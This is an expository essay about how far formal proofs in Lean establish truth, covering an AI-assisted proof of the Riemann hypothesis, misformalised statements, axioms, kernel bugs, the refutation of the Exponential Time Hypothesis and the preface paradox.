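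Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. An independent checker, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. It proves the same statements and also passed Rubinstein's checks, including those by six different kernels. This proof, which covers every height, is therefore far shorter than the Lean proof for heights up to 10⁸.

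Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran further checks on the proof, and two of them ended without a verdict. Older versions of two checkers did not support one kind of definition in the proof (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). They stopped and reported this, whereas a neural network normally returns an answer even when the input is unfamiliar. A newer version of one checker then accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes.

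The kernels have checked every step, but this doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and mathematicians still have a lot of work to do to understand the argument. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of AI models, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

### Whether the statement means what it should

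A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't tell whether the statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such proofs, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version, which doesn't exclude 0, is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove it, so people would probably discover the mistake.

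A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI models. In one problem, an assumption was that no number smaller than N was a period, but the formal definition of "period" made that impossible. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so the problem had a short, valid proof unrelated to the intended question.

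Lean's conventions cause other mistakes. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. As a result, (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 instead of 2. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0.

The Riemann hypothesis had a similar problem. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean's version has to return something there. Mathlib's statement now excludes s = 1. An early version did not, according to *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so it would have been false for a trivial reason if the placeholder value had been 0. (It is about −0.98.)

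Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis fits on one line and uses definitions that experts have checked, so there is very little doubt about what Alpöge's code proves. It is harder to be sure about the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom announced in October 2026. Xena points out that its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made it false. This is reasonable evidence, but it would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

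Trying to prove or disprove a statement is a good way to find such errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems. Its maintainers regularly run AI provers on the whole collection. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements, and they have fixed 291 so far. Some of the faults were in the original problem, as with a question by Paul Erdős that needed several extra conditions nobody had written down.

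A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in 2026, many with Lean code, and Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof. If so, the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument is right. The mismatch would not undermine the theorem itself, because the Lean code proves a statement that the *Formal Conjectures* project had written independently.

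### The axioms and the checker

Soundness also requires true axioms. Anyone can declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom in Lean and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel will accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Rubinstein and Sutherland therefore both listed the axioms behind the proof, and found only Lean's three standard ones. Under these axioms, two statements are equal if each implies the other, an object can be picked from any nonempty collection, and equivalent objects can be treated as a single object.

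Most mathematicians readily accept these axioms. Hales cites a result by Benjamin Werner that a logic like Lean's can be translated into ordinary set theory plus some assumptions about very large infinite sets. If that set theory contains no contradiction, neither does the logic. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so every such argument has to assume something.

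The kernel is also a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that a certain calculation always ends at 1: halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, and repeat. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The old nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug, and the proof contained an expression that both programs wrongly accepted. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could have "proved" any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

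Lawrence Paulson, who develops a rival proof assistant, took this as a reason to doubt the value of a second checker. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an AI system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's observation may still have been accurate, because these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from false proofs that someone had put forward. But they show that the two programs often fail in different places.

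Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes the underlying set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, with a proof that the translation follows the same method.

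Both programs accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A checking error could have let a false proof through only if several separately written programs had all missed the flaw. The Collatz episode shows that this can happen with two programs, one of them out of date, but it is extremely unlikely with six.

### When a premise turns out to be false

Deduction works in the same way whether or not its premises are true. Suppose we change the three-line proof to this:

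1. 7 is even.
2. If 7 is even, then 7 + 2 is even.
3. 9 is even.

The third line still follows from the first two, but the first is false and so is the conclusion. If we replace "7 + 2" with "7 + 7", the conclusion becomes "14 is even", which happens to be true. So when a premise is false, a correct deduction doesn't show whether the conclusion is true.

Computer scientists faced this problem on a large scale in October 2026. Many of their results depended on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them, and the task is to decide whether any set of choices meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ attempts. Much faster methods were known, but their running time still grew exponentially. The hypothesis was that this is unavoidable, meaning that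 for some fixed number δ above zero, every method would need at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a method that eventually beats 2^(δn) for every δ, however small. As Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. A stronger version of the hypothesis fell with it. (The famous question of whether P equals NP is still open, because the new methods may still need far more steps than any fixed power of n.)

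The deductions from the hypothesis were still correct, but the hypothesis no longer supported their conclusions. Some of those conclusions are now known to be false. For example, researchers had deduced that it takes exponential time to color n points with three colors so that no two linked points match. But we can turn any such coloring problem into 3-SAT by using three variables for each point, one for each color. The conditions require that every point has a color and that linked points do not share one. The resulting 3-SAT problem has only 3n variables, so the new method also solves the coloring problem in less than exponential time.

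Other conclusions may still be true. The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The textbook method takes about N² steps for texts of length N. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if the stronger hypothesis is true, no method is substantially faster. Because that hypothesis is false, their theorem no longer gives any reason to think a faster method is impossible, but the refutation doesn't provide a faster method either.

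The proof of the Riemann hypothesis removed the condition from results that had assumed it. Schoenfeld's bound on the difference between π(x) and li(x) had depended on the hypothesis for fifty years, and in November 2026 it became an unconditional theorem without any change to his argument.

### The preface paradox

Outside mathematics, people usually reason from premises that are very likely but not certain. In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described a puzzle about such beliefs. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one. But the author also knows that books of this kind nearly always contain mistakes, and says in the preface that this one surely does too. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

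If 100 claims are all true, the claim that joins them with "and" is also true. But joining claims that are each very likely to be true can produce one that is probably false. If each of 100 claims has a 99% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. If they are not independent, that chance can be anything from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if the claims are either all true or all false, and 0% if exactly one claim must be false and each is equally likely to be that one.

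The same arithmetic shows why a kernel helps with a very long proof. If people had checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind Alpöge's result by hand, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of missing an error in each, the chance that no error remained would be only about 23%. With a kernel, most of the remaining doubt is about the statement, the axioms and the checking programs, and that doubt doesn't grow in proportion to the number of steps.

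Philosophers disagree about what the author should believe. Henry Kyburg held that it can be rational to accept each of several claims without accepting their conjunction. This fits the probabilities well and lets the author keep every belief, including the one in the preface, but those beliefs cannot all be true. Critics also object that we could then rationally accept every premise of an argument and still reject what follows from them together.

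Ernest Adams's work on probability and logic partly answers that objection. In a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false is never greater than the sum of the chances that the premises are false. If three premises are each 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is at least 97% likely to be true, but with 100 such premises the sum reaches 100% and the bound no longer guarantees anything. On this view, deduction from uncertain premises is safe if there are few of them, or if each is certain enough.

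Others want to keep the rule that people should accept whatever follows from their beliefs taken together, so they have to deny that the author fully believes every claim in the book. Hannes Leitgeb suggests that by publishing the book, the author commits only to the view that the vast majority of its claims are true, which is consistent with the preface. This describes a long reference book quite well but is less convincing for a short one, where the author seems willing to stand behind any sentence a reader picks out.

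Richard Jeffrey defended a more radical response, which is to stop treating belief as all or nothing and use only degrees of confidence. The author is then 99% confident in each claim and, if the claims are independent, 37% confident that all of them are true, so there is no contradiction. But people still have to decide which claims to assert and build on, and probabilities alone don't determine which.
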